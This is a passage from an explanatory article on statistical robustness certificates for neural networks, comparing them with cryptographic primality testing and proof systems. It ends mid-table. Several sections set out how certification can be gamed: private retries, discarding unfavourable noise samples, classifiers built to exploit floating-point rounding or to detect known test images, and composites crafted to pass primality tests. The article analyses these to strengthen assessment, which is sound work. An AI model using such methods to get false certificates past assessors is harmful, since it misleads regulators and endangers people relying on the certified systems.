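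Deterministic tools can also bound the violation fraction. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into boxes, prove that some are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and add up the probabilities of each kind. On nine networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, the proven lower and upper limits on the probability of safe behaviour were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart. These limits have no sampling error, but they are far too wide for a target of 10⁻⁹. The networks also have only five inputs, and the number of boxes can grow very quickly as inputs are added.

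### RoMA

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, replaces the search for rare failures with a bell curve. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it for perturbations that arise naturally, such as scratches on a lens, and explicitly left out malicious ones. It has four steps:

1. Draw random perturbations of an input, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and run the network on each.
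2. Record the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong class.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, apply a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make their distribution more bell-shaped, and test again. If the second test also fails, return no result.
4. Use the mean and standard deviation to calculate how often a normal variable would exceed a chosen threshold, such as a confidence of 60% in the wrong class.

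In one example, the wrong-class scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA estimated that about 96% of perturbations were harmless.

Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images produced normally distributed scores before the transformation. After the transformation, RoMA returned a result on 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another.

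Levy and Katz argue that the normality test makes the results sound because it prevents RoMA from treating a non-normal distribution as normal. But passing the test only means that the sample showed no clear departure from normality. A violation fraction of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, and 1,000 normal samples seldom include a value more than 3.5 standard deviations above it, so the test has no data near the threshold.

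Suppose one perturbation in 100,000 triggers an unusual fault and produces a confident wrong answer. A sample of 1,000 perturbations will miss the fault 99% of the time. The sampled scores may then look normally distributed, and RoMA could report an error probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true value is 10⁻⁵. Even if the scores were normally distributed, RoMA would still have to estimate their mean and standard deviation. With 1,000 samples and a reported value of 10⁻⁹, a 99.9% upper confidence limit would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

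In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that splits the input space into regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On six small synthetic networks with violation fractions from 10.6% to 95.4%, the two methods agreed to within one percentage point. Exact Count ran for 24 hours on each of five ACAS Xu networks without finishing, so there are no exact values to check RoMA's results against on those networks.

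One percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Agreement at this level shows that RoMA can estimate common failures, but so can counting violations in random runs. With 10,000 runs, counting could estimate a violation fraction of 10.6% to within about one percentage point at 99.9% confidence, without assuming anything about the distribution of scores. RoMA also underestimated the violation fraction on four of the six networks, which is the unsafe direction. In the largest relative underestimate, it gave 9.6% when the exact value was 10.6%.

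In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended RoMA to score a whole class of images. They averaged RoMA's results over 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class and obtained scores between 99.52% and 99.91%. They then used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its true value, to calculate the chance that a score was off by more than five percentage points. For the worst class, this chance was less than 0.16%.

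A margin of five percentage points is useless for a target of 10⁻⁹, and the 0.16% is also doubtful. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that individual results can never exceed, but the calculation used five standard deviations either side of the average. With the only certain limits, zero and one, the inequality guarantees only that the probability of a five-point overestimate is at most 61%.

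### A proposal to certify automatic braking

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage procedure for regulators. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and defines the perturbations that the system must withstand. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. The procedure needs no access to the network's internals, so an outside body could repeat it after every software update.

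Levy and Perl's example is a camera system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They take a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour from aviation and divide it among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The developer then collects images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, simulates the three kinds of disturbance on each, and runs RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Perl describe this procedure but report no measurements from an actual braking network. They name certifying a deployed system as a priority for future work.

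The first stage is valuable regardless of the second, because it makes somebody state publicly how much risk is acceptable. The second stage cannot establish a risk as low as 10⁻⁹. The proposal uses Hoeffding's inequality to set the number of samples, and at 99% confidence, a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. In gRoMA each sample is a separate image, so the developer would need that many pictures of pedestrians, even if the network handled all of them perfectly. The zero-failure bound would still need 4.6 billion independent trials.

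The units also differ, since RoMA estimates a probability per perturbation and the limit is per hour. At ten frames a second, if every wrong frame counted as a failure, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per frame.

Levy and Perl also cite the one-point agreement with exact counting as if it covered the ACAS Xu networks, on which Exact Count never finished. They acknowledge several weaknesses, including that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic set of failures, which would lead to an unsafe system being certified. If the scores are not normally distributed, they suggest narrowing the range of perturbations until the scores are, and declaring the rest uncertified, but the excluded perturbations may be the dangerous ones.

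### A trial on vision-based landing

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, apply sampling to a less strict requirement. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The network they study finds the runway in camera images during landing, and under their hazard analysis it may miss the runway with a probability of up to 10⁻⁴ per approach. The limit is this loose because the aircraft has other checks on the network's output, including a health monitor and independent position estimates from satellite navigation and radio guidance.

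The trial varies operating conditions instead of pixels. For simplicity, it varies only two: the distance to the runway (up to four nautical miles) and the angle of descent (usually close to three degrees). Each has a probability distribution that represents normal operation. An algorithm called Bayesian safety validation chooses a combination of the two and tests the network on a simulated image of it. The algorithm uses the results to fit a statistical map of where the network fails, and uses the map to choose the next test. It then weights the failure regions by how often the aircraft would encounter them.

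After 33 rounds, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had deliberately stopped early to show what a developer should do after a failed test. One option is to switch the runway detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they report that it would meet the limit. Another is to tell the developers in general terms where the network fails, so that they can improve it without training on the test images. Real flights at the chosen test points can also show whether the simulator is realistic.

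The result is useful because it shows where the detector fails and offers a practical remedy, but it is an estimate from a fitted map, not a guaranteed upper bound. Each test also covers one position, whereas a real approach passes through many, so converting failures per image into failures per approach needs separate justification. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, plain sampling could provide an upper bound with 99.9% confidence. This would take about 69,000 independent simulated cases without a failure, provided that the simulator and the assumed distributions are accurate.

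### Which hazards the guarantee suits

A bound on the violation fraction suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise or changing light, if engineers know the distribution well enough to sample from it. Testing must also be able to verify the target fraction. Limits of 10⁻⁴ or even 10⁻⁶ are practical with a fast simulator, especially when other equipment can catch an occasional error.

How long a disturbance lasts also matters. If a camera takes 36,000 frames an hour with fresh noise in each, a violation fraction of 10⁻⁶ means about one wrong frame every 28 hours. Software that compares successive frames can often correct an isolated error. A scratch on the lens stays in place, so it can cause the same mistake in frame after frame. Testers should therefore treat each scratch as one draw and follow its effect over a whole journey.

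The guarantee is unsuitable when someone can choose the perturbation, for example by altering a road sign or tampering with a medical scan, because the violation fraction does not limit how often such attacks succeed. Levy and Katz argue that widely used systems, such as those in aircraft, are more likely to encounter random disturbances than malicious ones. That may well be true, but it only concerns how often attacks happen.

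## Where a small chance of error is already accepted: cryptography and mathematics

Cryptographers assume that an attacker will choose the worst possible input, yet they routinely rely on random sampling, most often to conclude that a large number is prime. The usual test can wrongly accept a composite number, but a few dozen repetitions reduce the chance of this to below 2⁻¹²⁸, and official standards accept the result in place of a proof. This precedent supports smoothing certificates only if certifiers work under similar conditions. A developer who draws the noise in private and accepts an error probability of α = 0.001 does not meet those conditions.

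### The Miller–Rabin test

RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, needs two secret primes of about 300 digits or more. Software finds each prime by testing random odd numbers for primality until one passes.

The Miller–Rabin test uses a property of remainders. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 on division by n are 1 and n − 1. A composite n usually has others, and finding one proves that n is composite. Each round has four steps:

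1. Write n − 1 as 2ᵉ × d, with d odd.
2. Pick a random base a and compute the remainder of aᵈ on division by n.
3. Square the result up to e − 1 times, taking the remainder each time.
4. If the first remainder is 1, or any remainder in the sequence is n − 1, the number passes the round. Otherwise it is certainly composite.

For n = 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, n − 1 is 2⁴ × 35. With base 2, the first remainder is 2³⁵ mod 561 = 263, and repeated squaring modulo 561 gives 166, then 67, then 1. Since the square of 67 leaves 1 but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 cannot be prime. An older test, which only checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1, accepts 561 for every base that shares no factor with 561.

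Monier and Rabin proved that for every odd composite number except 9, at most a quarter of the possible bases let it pass the Miller–Rabin test. The probability that it passes t rounds with independent random bases is therefore at most 4⁻ᵗ. The documentation of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, specifies at least 64 rounds, which limits this probability to 2⁻¹²⁸, and at least 128 rounds for numbers above 2,048 bits, which lowers the limit to 2⁻²⁵⁶.

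Like CERTIFY, the test errs in only one harmful direction. A prime always passes, and a verdict of "composite" is always right.

### What the standards accept

FIPS 186-5, the digital signature standard from the US standards agency NIST, lets developers use either provable or probable primes for the same purpose. Provable primes come from a construction that guarantees primality, and probable primes come from tests such as Miller–Rabin. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Prime number generation*, also covers both approaches and permits an error probability of up to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

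For a 1,024-bit prime, NIST asks for four rounds of the Miller–Rabin test to reach an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and five to reach 2⁻¹¹². For 2,048 bits, four rounds are enough for 2⁻¹⁴⁴. These probabilities are far below the 1/256 chance that the worst composite passes four rounds, because they apply to candidates that the software itself picked at random. Composites that fool many bases are extremely rare among large random numbers, so a random number that passes even a few rounds is almost certainly prime.

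NIST warns readers not to confuse the chance that a given composite passes the test with the chance that a number that has passed is composite. The second matters most to someone generating a prime, while the first may matter more to someone checking a number that another party supplied. α differs from the share of issued certificates that are false in the same way. An assessor who receives a developer's claim is like the person checking a supplied number, so the worst-case figure is the relevant one.

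NIST also considers the consequences of an error. If one of a user's RSA primes is actually composite, the error affects only that user's transactions and is soon discovered, because the user's signatures will almost certainly fail to verify. A false robustness certificate, however, could go unnoticed until somebody finds a perturbation that it wrongly rules out, and the same network may be running in thousands of vehicles.

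### Composites built to pass

Applying error estimates for random numbers to numbers supplied by an adversary has caused real failures. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) examined the primality tests in more than a dozen cryptographic libraries and constructed composite numbers designed to pass them.

| Library | How it tested numbers | Stated chance of accepting a composite | Chance for the constructed composite |
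|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | Random bases, but only two rounds at 2,048 bits | Below 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1/16 |
| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | Pseudorandom bases from a fixed seed | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% for up to 15 rounds |
| LibTomMath 1.0.1 | The first t primes on a fixed list | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% |
| JSBN 1.4 | Random picks from a fixed list of primes | Below 2⁻ᵗ | 100% |

OpenSSL chose its bases unpredictably but ran too few rounds of the test. If x is odd and both 2x + 1 and 4x + 1 are prime, their product passes the test for almost a quarter of all bases, which is the theorem's upper limit. Two rounds therefore accept it about once in 16 attempts. Software that silently rejects bad numbers offers no protection here, because an attacker can keep sending them until one is accepted.

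GMP's bases looked random, but its generator started from the same state every time, so the bases for any given number were fixed. Albrecht and colleagues could therefore search on their own computers for a composite that passed the test for all of them. They found a 1,024-bit composite that always passes 15 rounds, the minimum the library recommended. When bases came from a fixed list, they could construct a composite that passes for every base on the list, so extra rounds make no difference.

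Such numbers can be used to spy on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret key using public numbers, some of which must be prime. If a malicious server or developer supplies a composite disguised as a prime, an eavesdropper can work out the key. Albrecht and colleagues built parameters of this kind that passed the checks in two libraries, Bouncy Castle and Botan. They did not work against OpenSSL because it requires a stricter form of prime for this purpose. In *Fooling primality tests on smartcards*, Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda (2020) applied the approach to devices whose code outsiders cannot read.

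The theorem was correct, but the libraries had either broken its condition that the bases be random or used an error rate meant for randomly chosen numbers. The manual of the operating system OpenBSD now warns that numbers from an untrusted source need many more checks. Massimo and Paterson (2020), in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, designed a test that takes only the number to be tested, so developers no longer choose how many checks to run. Its error probability is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ for every input.

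Albrecht and colleagues recommended Baillie–PSW, a test that combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a different kind of test. It can run without randomness, and nobody knows of a composite that passes it. But nobody has proved that none exists, and a heuristic argument suggests that infinitely many do. A deterministic procedure can therefore give a weaker guarantee than a random one with a proven error bound.

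### Soundness error and private retries

Randomness also lets a computer check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a table C. If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes about 10¹² steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r and then A by the result, and compare the final product with C times r, which takes about 3 × 10⁸ steps.

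If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime q, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/q. This is the check's soundness error, the greatest probability that the checker accepts a false statement, whatever the prover does. With q near 2³¹, it is about one in two billion. Five independent columns reduce it to about 2⁻¹⁵⁵.

The prover must commit to C before seeing r. A prover who knows r in advance can easily add errors to C that cancel out when multiplied by r, so the false answer passes with certainty.

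In a live exchange, the checker picks r after receiving C, and a cheating prover gets one chance each time. With an error probability of 2⁻³¹ and one attempt a second, a cheat would succeed about once in 68 years, and the checker would probably stop answering after the first few failures. Many applications, however, need a proof that anyone can check later without talking to the prover. The standard solution, the Fiat–Shamir transform, computes r by applying a hash function to the statement and the prover's messages. The hash function's output is unpredictable but repeatable, so anyone can recompute r and confirm that the prover didn't choose it freely.

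But the prover can now retry in private. If the first r exposes the false C, the prover changes one entry, computes the new r and tries again. With an error probability of 2⁻³¹, a prover making a million attempts a second would need about 36 minutes to get a false C accepted. With 2⁻¹²⁸, a billion computers each making a billion attempts a second would need about 10¹³ years. Designers of non-interactive proofs therefore aim for about 128 bits of security, meaning that an attacker needs around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

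### Proven and conjectured security

Many deployed proof systems reach their security target only under an unproven assumption. Hash-based SNARKs are short non-interactive proofs that a long computation was done correctly. Developers of the Ethereum blockchain want to use them to check whole blocks of transactions. The prover encodes a record of the computation with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy, and the checker looks up a few random positions to test whether the record is close to a valid encoding.

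If the record differs from every valid encoding in more than a share δ of positions, k random lookups all miss the differences with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵏ. A larger δ therefore means fewer lookups and shorter proofs. In simplified terms, for an encoding four times as long as the data, theorems support δ of about 1/2, while the conjecture allowed values close to 3/4. Reducing the error probability to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 128 lookups when δ is 1/2 and about 64 when it is close to 3/4.

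In late 2025, several groups of mathematicians showed that part of the conjectured range is unsafe. *Proximity Gaps*, an explainer by the security company zkSecurity, describes three papers with such results, released within a week. A large middle range remains undecided, and two of the papers show that settling it is as hard as a known open problem in coding theory. According to zkSecurity, using only settings in the proven range roughly doubles proof size and checking time, while moving to the nearest settings not known to be unsafe adds only 2–3%.

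People disagree about which of these to do. Kadianakis (2025), writing for the Ethereum Foundation in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warns that "what was advertised as 100 bits might actually be 80", in which case an attack would take about a million times less computation. Kadianakis considers provable security the only reasonable course, since anyone who can forge a proof can create money from nothing. The Foundation asked development teams for 100 provable bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, moved the 128-bit deadline to early December. By contrast, a 2026 episode of the podcast Zero Knowledge described the new results as slightly degrading conjectured security.

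The gap was still open in August 2026, when the Ethereum Foundation, in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), invited people to use AI agents to try to raise the proven figure for one test problem to 128 bits. The Foundation acknowledges in the post that deployed systems have their full 128-bit security only if the conjectures are true.

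Smoothing has an advantage here because its α does not depend on a conjecture. RoMA is closer to the settings that rely on one, because it assumes a normal distribution.

A proven bound covers only the procedure that the proof describes. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that an AI auditor found a missing check in a library for OpenVM, a system that proves programs ran correctly. Without the check, a malicious prover could forge any equation of a type that the library was supposed to verify. The underlying proof system was sound, and no choice of soundness error would have prevented this. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service, to withdraw their funds. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that today's computers can attack the cryptographic system that Tornado Cash uses.

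### How smoothing compares

Cryptographers tolerate the error in these tests because four conditions hold together:

- The bound applies to the worst possible input.
- The error falls exponentially with the amount of work.
- The adversary can neither predict nor choose the random numbers.
- Anyone who doubts the result can check it again.

CERTIFY meets the condition on worst-case inputs, but the less computationally demanding proxy certificates do not, because their error rate is only an average. CERTIFY also meets the condition on work, unlike tests that bound the violation fraction, because α = 2⁻¹²⁸ takes only 13 to 18 times the customary number of samples in the cases worked out earlier.

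Researchers often fix the seed of the random number generator so that others can reproduce their results, which is sensible for a benchmark. In a safety assessment, using a seed known in advance would repeat GMP's mistake, because a developer could search for a network or an image that does well on those particular draws. The quality of the generator also matters, and researchers have attacked smoothing through its noise source.

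Rechecking a smoothing certificate is harder than rechecking that a number is prime. Anyone can repeat a primality test with a few lines of code, but repeating a certificate takes about 100,000 runs per image and access to the network, which a company may want to keep secret. The result also varies slightly. For an image on which 80% of noisy copies agree, the certified radius is typically 0.828σ and varies by about 0.005σ from one certification to the next. A claim of 0.828σ would therefore fail about half of all rechecks, while a claim of 0.81σ would almost always pass, so developers should state a radius slightly below the one they measured.

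Independent rechecks greatly reduce the chance of accepting a false claim when the claim must pass every one. If three assessors each test the same claim with fresh noise at α = 0.001, a false claim passes all three with probability at most 10⁻⁹.

### A developer who retries

A false certificate instead becomes more likely when a developer can run the certifier many times and report only the best result. Suppose a claimed radius is slightly too large and each run accepts it with probability 0.001. The developer then needs 1,000 runs on average to get it accepted. The chance of at least one acceptance is 50% after 693 runs and 99% after about 4,600. On the hardware Cohen and colleagues used in 2019, 1,000 runs take about 31 hours, and the resulting certificate looks the same as one obtained in a single run.

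However, simple retrying can increase the claimed radius only slightly. If the true agreement is 80%, the theorem supports a radius of 0.842σ. It would take a thousand runs to exceed this at all, and even a trillion would yield only about 0.86σ.

A developer who controls the individual draws can distort the result much more. If the network gives the same answer on 80% of noisy copies, the developer can draw about 125,000 copies, discard the roughly 25,000 that get a different answer, and report that the remaining 100,000 all agree. This raises the certified radius from 0.83σ to 3.81σ. Lowering α doesn't prevent the cheating, and neither does logging the noise, because an assessor who runs the network on the logged draws will get exactly the reported count. Primality testing has the same weakness if whoever supplies the number also chooses the Miller–Rabin bases.

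The best remedy is for the assessor to draw the noise after the developer has fixed the network, the images and the claimed radius, which restores the order of a live exchange. An α of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹ then leaves a wide margin, as long as the assessor limits the number of attempts.

If the assessor cannot take part, the certifier can derive the noise from a hash of the network, the image and the claim. The developer can then no longer discard draws, but can still get new noise by changing one unimportant weight. Each retry takes far more computation than a hash because it involves running the network thousands of times. At α = 10⁻⁹ and 110 seconds a run, an average of a billion runs would occupy 10,000 of the 2019 graphics cards for about four months. Newer hardware or abandoning unpromising runs early would shorten this. Since a smaller α has only a small downside, 2⁻¹²⁸ is a sensible choice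 for certificates made in private.

### Whether a probabilistic proof gives knowledge

Mathematicians use Miller–Rabin, but they don't normally accept a probabilistic test as a proof of a theorem. The philosopher Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), argued that they have no good grounds for rejecting such proofs. They accept deductive proofs that leave out steps, or that are so long and complicated that they are likely to contain errors. The chance of a mistake in such a deductive proof can be far higher than the chance that a composite number passes 50 rounds of testing. Fallis saw no relevant difference that favours the deductive proof if the aim is to believe truths and avoid falsehoods.

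Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that the steps of a deductive proof can convince an expert who doesn't trust its author, while a probabilistic proof requires that trust. Someone who reads a list of 50 bases for which a number passed a primality test has to take the author's word that the bases were random, because the author could have tried thousands and listed only the successful ones. The reader can run the test again with new bases, but is then convinced by that test and not by the author's list.

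Fallis replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and the Collective Epistemic Goals of Mathematicians* (2011). He agreed that mathematicians' shared aims matter as well as their individual ones, but argued that transferability does not justify rejecting probabilistic proofs completely.

For safety certification, Easwaran's point is the more practical one. A developer who drew the noise honestly may have excellent reason to believe a smoothing certificate, but the regulator has only the developer's word that the draw was honest, and the developer has a commercial interest in the result. Fallis's argument applies once the regulator or an independent laboratory has drawn its own noise, because the assessor then has direct evidence and a known error bound. Deriving the noise from a hash also does much to make the certificate transferable, provided α is small enough that a developer who retries in private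 is still unlikely to obtain a false certificate.

### Errors in the hardware

A common defence of probabilistic tests is that computers themselves make mistakes more often than once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs, and recent data support this. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google finds a few faulty processor cores among every several thousand machines, and that these cores occasionally return wrong results without warning. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba, which found such faults in 3.61 of every 10,000. Graphics processors have the same problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) attributes six interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors to silent data corruption.

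At Alibaba's rate, a randomly chosen processor has about a 4 × 10⁻⁴ chance of being faulty. Even if a faulty processor gave a wrong verdict only once in a trillion runs, the probability of getting a wrong verdict this way would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, hundreds of trillions of times larger than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Hardware faults can also invalidate deterministic certificates. In branch and bound, one wrong number can make the certifier discard a case that contains an adversarial example. A single error in a smoothing run usually changes one vote out of 100,000, although an error in the final count or the radius calculation could do more damage. Repeating the work on a different machine protects both kinds of certificate.

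This defence works for an α of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but not for 0.001, the usual value in smoothing papers. Even if every faulty processor in Alibaba's survey issued a false certificate every time, hardware would cause fewer than four false certificates in 10,000, while an α of 0.001 allows up to ten.

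## Experiments on whether certificates hold in real software

The theorems behind both kinds of certificate assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round almost every result, generate random numbers with software and run code that may contain bugs. For smoothing, rounding or bad random numbers can make the true chance of a false certificate far higher than α. A repair that adds little computation removes the rounding problem. Deterministic verifiers have also certified inputs that had adversarial examples, and their certificates come with no stated error probability.

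### Rounding errors

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps about 16 significant digits in the 64-bit format and 7 in the 32-bit format. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0. Storable numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so adding 1 to 10¹⁷ has no effect.

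Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested whether floating-point rounding errors can invalidate certificates. They started with linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. A short formula gives the exact distance from an input to the boundary between the classes, so no attack within that distance should succeed. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed distance, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values.

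On random classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 50% when ordinary software measured the length of the perturbation, but was about 5% when the experimenters used a rigorous upper limit on the length. In one example with handwritten digits, the successful attack had a length of 333.6087764918924, just inside the certified radius of 333.6087764918925, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

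A difference in the thirteenth decimal place has no practical importance for a vehicle or a medical device, but rounding errors can be much larger. When Jin and colleagues combined inputs of 3.3 billion with weights of 3.3 billionths, the error in the radius reached about 1,000, so subtracting a small fixed margin from every radius is not a reliable fix.

### A disputed attack on smoothing

Jin and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing, using a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They certified about 2,100 images with α = 0.001, searched for adversarial perturbations against the base classifier, and tried 1,000 neighbouring floating-point versions of each. They counted an attack as successful if the smoothed classifier changed its answer within the certified radius.

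| Noise level σ | Success rate with 100 noisy copies | Success rate with 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Most of these rates are far above 0.1%, but in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce the result and doubt that it shows any false certificates. A smoothing certificate is about the majority vote over all possible noisy copies of an input, but Jin and colleagues appear to have judged each attack by a simple majority vote among a sample of those copies, which can be wrong by chance.

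Suppose 60% of all noisy copies of an attacked image still receive the original class. The smoothed classifier's answer is therefore unchanged, but a sample of 100 copies will give the other class a majority about 1.7% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts with independent samples, at least one misleading majority is almost certain. To show that a certificate is false, an experimenter needs a lead for the wrong class that is statistically significant after correcting for the number of attempts.

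The table fits this explanation. Taking 10,000 copies instead of 100 allows larger certified radii, which should make a real rounding fault easier to exploit, but the success rate fell at every noise level. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to α, so the experiment is weak evidence that rounding breaks smoothing certificates.

### Classifiers built to receive false certificates

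Voráček and Hein found much clearer evidence by designing classifiers that exploit rounding. Their simplest example uses a one-pixel image. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from the pixel value, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the original value. In exact arithmetic the two would always be equal, but on a computer the subtraction and addition can lose the last few digits.

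If the original pixel is 210/255, essentially all noisy copies pass this test, because adding the noise has already removed the digits that the test would lose. If the original pixel is 0, only 46% pass. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at 210/255 and class 0 at 0, which is 0.82 away. With σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure still certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255.

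The smoothing theorem relies on heavy overlap between the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly altered image. In floating-point arithmetic, the last digits of a noisy pixel contain some information about the original value. Voráček and Hein found that for most pixel values, there is another value at most 2/255 away for which at least 1% of the noisy values could have come from only one of the two.

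A 1% difference is small for one pixel value, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If half of them differ in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of the other is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Among 100,000 copies, the chance that any could have come from both images is at most about 2%. A base classifier that uses the last digits can treat the two images completely differently, so its votes on one are almost no evidence of how it would vote on the other.

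Voráček and Hein used rounding tests to build a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. Standard smoothing, with α = 0.001, certified every image as correct and robust within a radius of 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The rounding tests need only linear layers and ReLUs, the components of an ordinary network.

The true probability of a false certificate here is close to 1. Lowering α hardly helps, because almost all the copies in the one-pixel example agree, and even α = 2⁻¹²⁸ would leave a radius of about 1.56. α only covers bad luck in the sampling. Repeating the test with fresh noise would not help either, because this is a systematic fault, a design mistake that causes failure every time its trigger occurs.

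### How a dishonest company could use this

Voráček and Hein describe how a company could exploit the fault if it knew a certification agency's test images in advance. It could combine an ordinary neural network with a classifier like the one above. On the test images and their close neighbours, the system would use that classifier's answers, which would have large certified radii. On all other images, the classifier's noisy votes would split roughly evenly, and the system would use the ordinary network instead.

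The product would then work normally in service, but its excellent certificates would not reflect its actual robustness. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during those tests.

Having the assessor draw the noise stops a developer from discarding unfavourable samples, but it does not prevent this fraud. Choosing new test images after the developer has finalised the network would stop this version. Requiring arithmetic for which the theorem holds is safer.

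### Smoothing with sound arithmetic

One fix is to round each noisy image to a coarse grid before passing it to the network, which removes the revealing digits. But if a value is almost exactly halfway between two grid points, an earlier rounding error could still change whether it is rounded up or down. Voráček and Hein estimate that about 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images would contain no such value, but only about 86% of noisy ImageNet images, which are much larger. Rounding errors in the software that generates Gaussian noise would also remain.

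They therefore avoid adding floating-point noise altogether:

1. Before certification, calculate the exact probability of each possible rounded noise value, using software that can work to any required precision.
2. Give each value a share of the 64-bit integers in proportion to its probability.
3. For each pixel, draw a random 64-bit integer, look up the corresponding noise value and add it to the pixel in whole steps.
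4. If an integer falls exactly on the border between two shares, count that noisy copy as a vote against the candidate class.

The last step is almost never needed, because for 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that even one integer falls on a border is less than 4 in a million. The rest of CERTIFY is unchanged. If the random bits are fair, the probability of a false certificate is again at most α. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius drops to 0.6, below the 0.82 distance to the other class.

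The repair has almost no effect on the certified accuracy of ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the standard and sound versions never differed by more than one percentage point, and neither was consistently higher. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, for example, one model scored 60.2% with standard smoothing and 60.0% with the sound version.

| Seconds per image | Standard smoothing | Sound, same noise for all images | Sound, new noise for each image |
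|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

The added running time is negligible only if the certifier reuses its noise across images. For a test set chosen in advance, the error probability for each image is still at most α, although errors on different images are no longer independent. A live system needs new noise for each image, because an adversary who learned the reused noise could search for images on which it misleads the certifier. Generating new noise each time made this implementation 3 to 15 times slower. Voráček and Hein regard the slow sampling as a programming issue, so faster code may well remove much of the slowdown.

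Rounding errors inside the network need no repair, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, even one that behaves randomly, provided that the deployed classifier runs the same way as the certified one. The classifier's answers also must not depend on earlier queries. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another after that.

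### Tampered random numbers

Smoothing also fails if the noise does not follow the distribution the theorem assumes. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) modified the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library. NumPy turns each random 64-bit number into one noise value. Eight of the bits select a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the rest determine the position within the slice.

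Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 10,000 noisy copies of each, then compared the radii with those from the unmodified generator.

| Change to the noise | Images with a radius more than doubled | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
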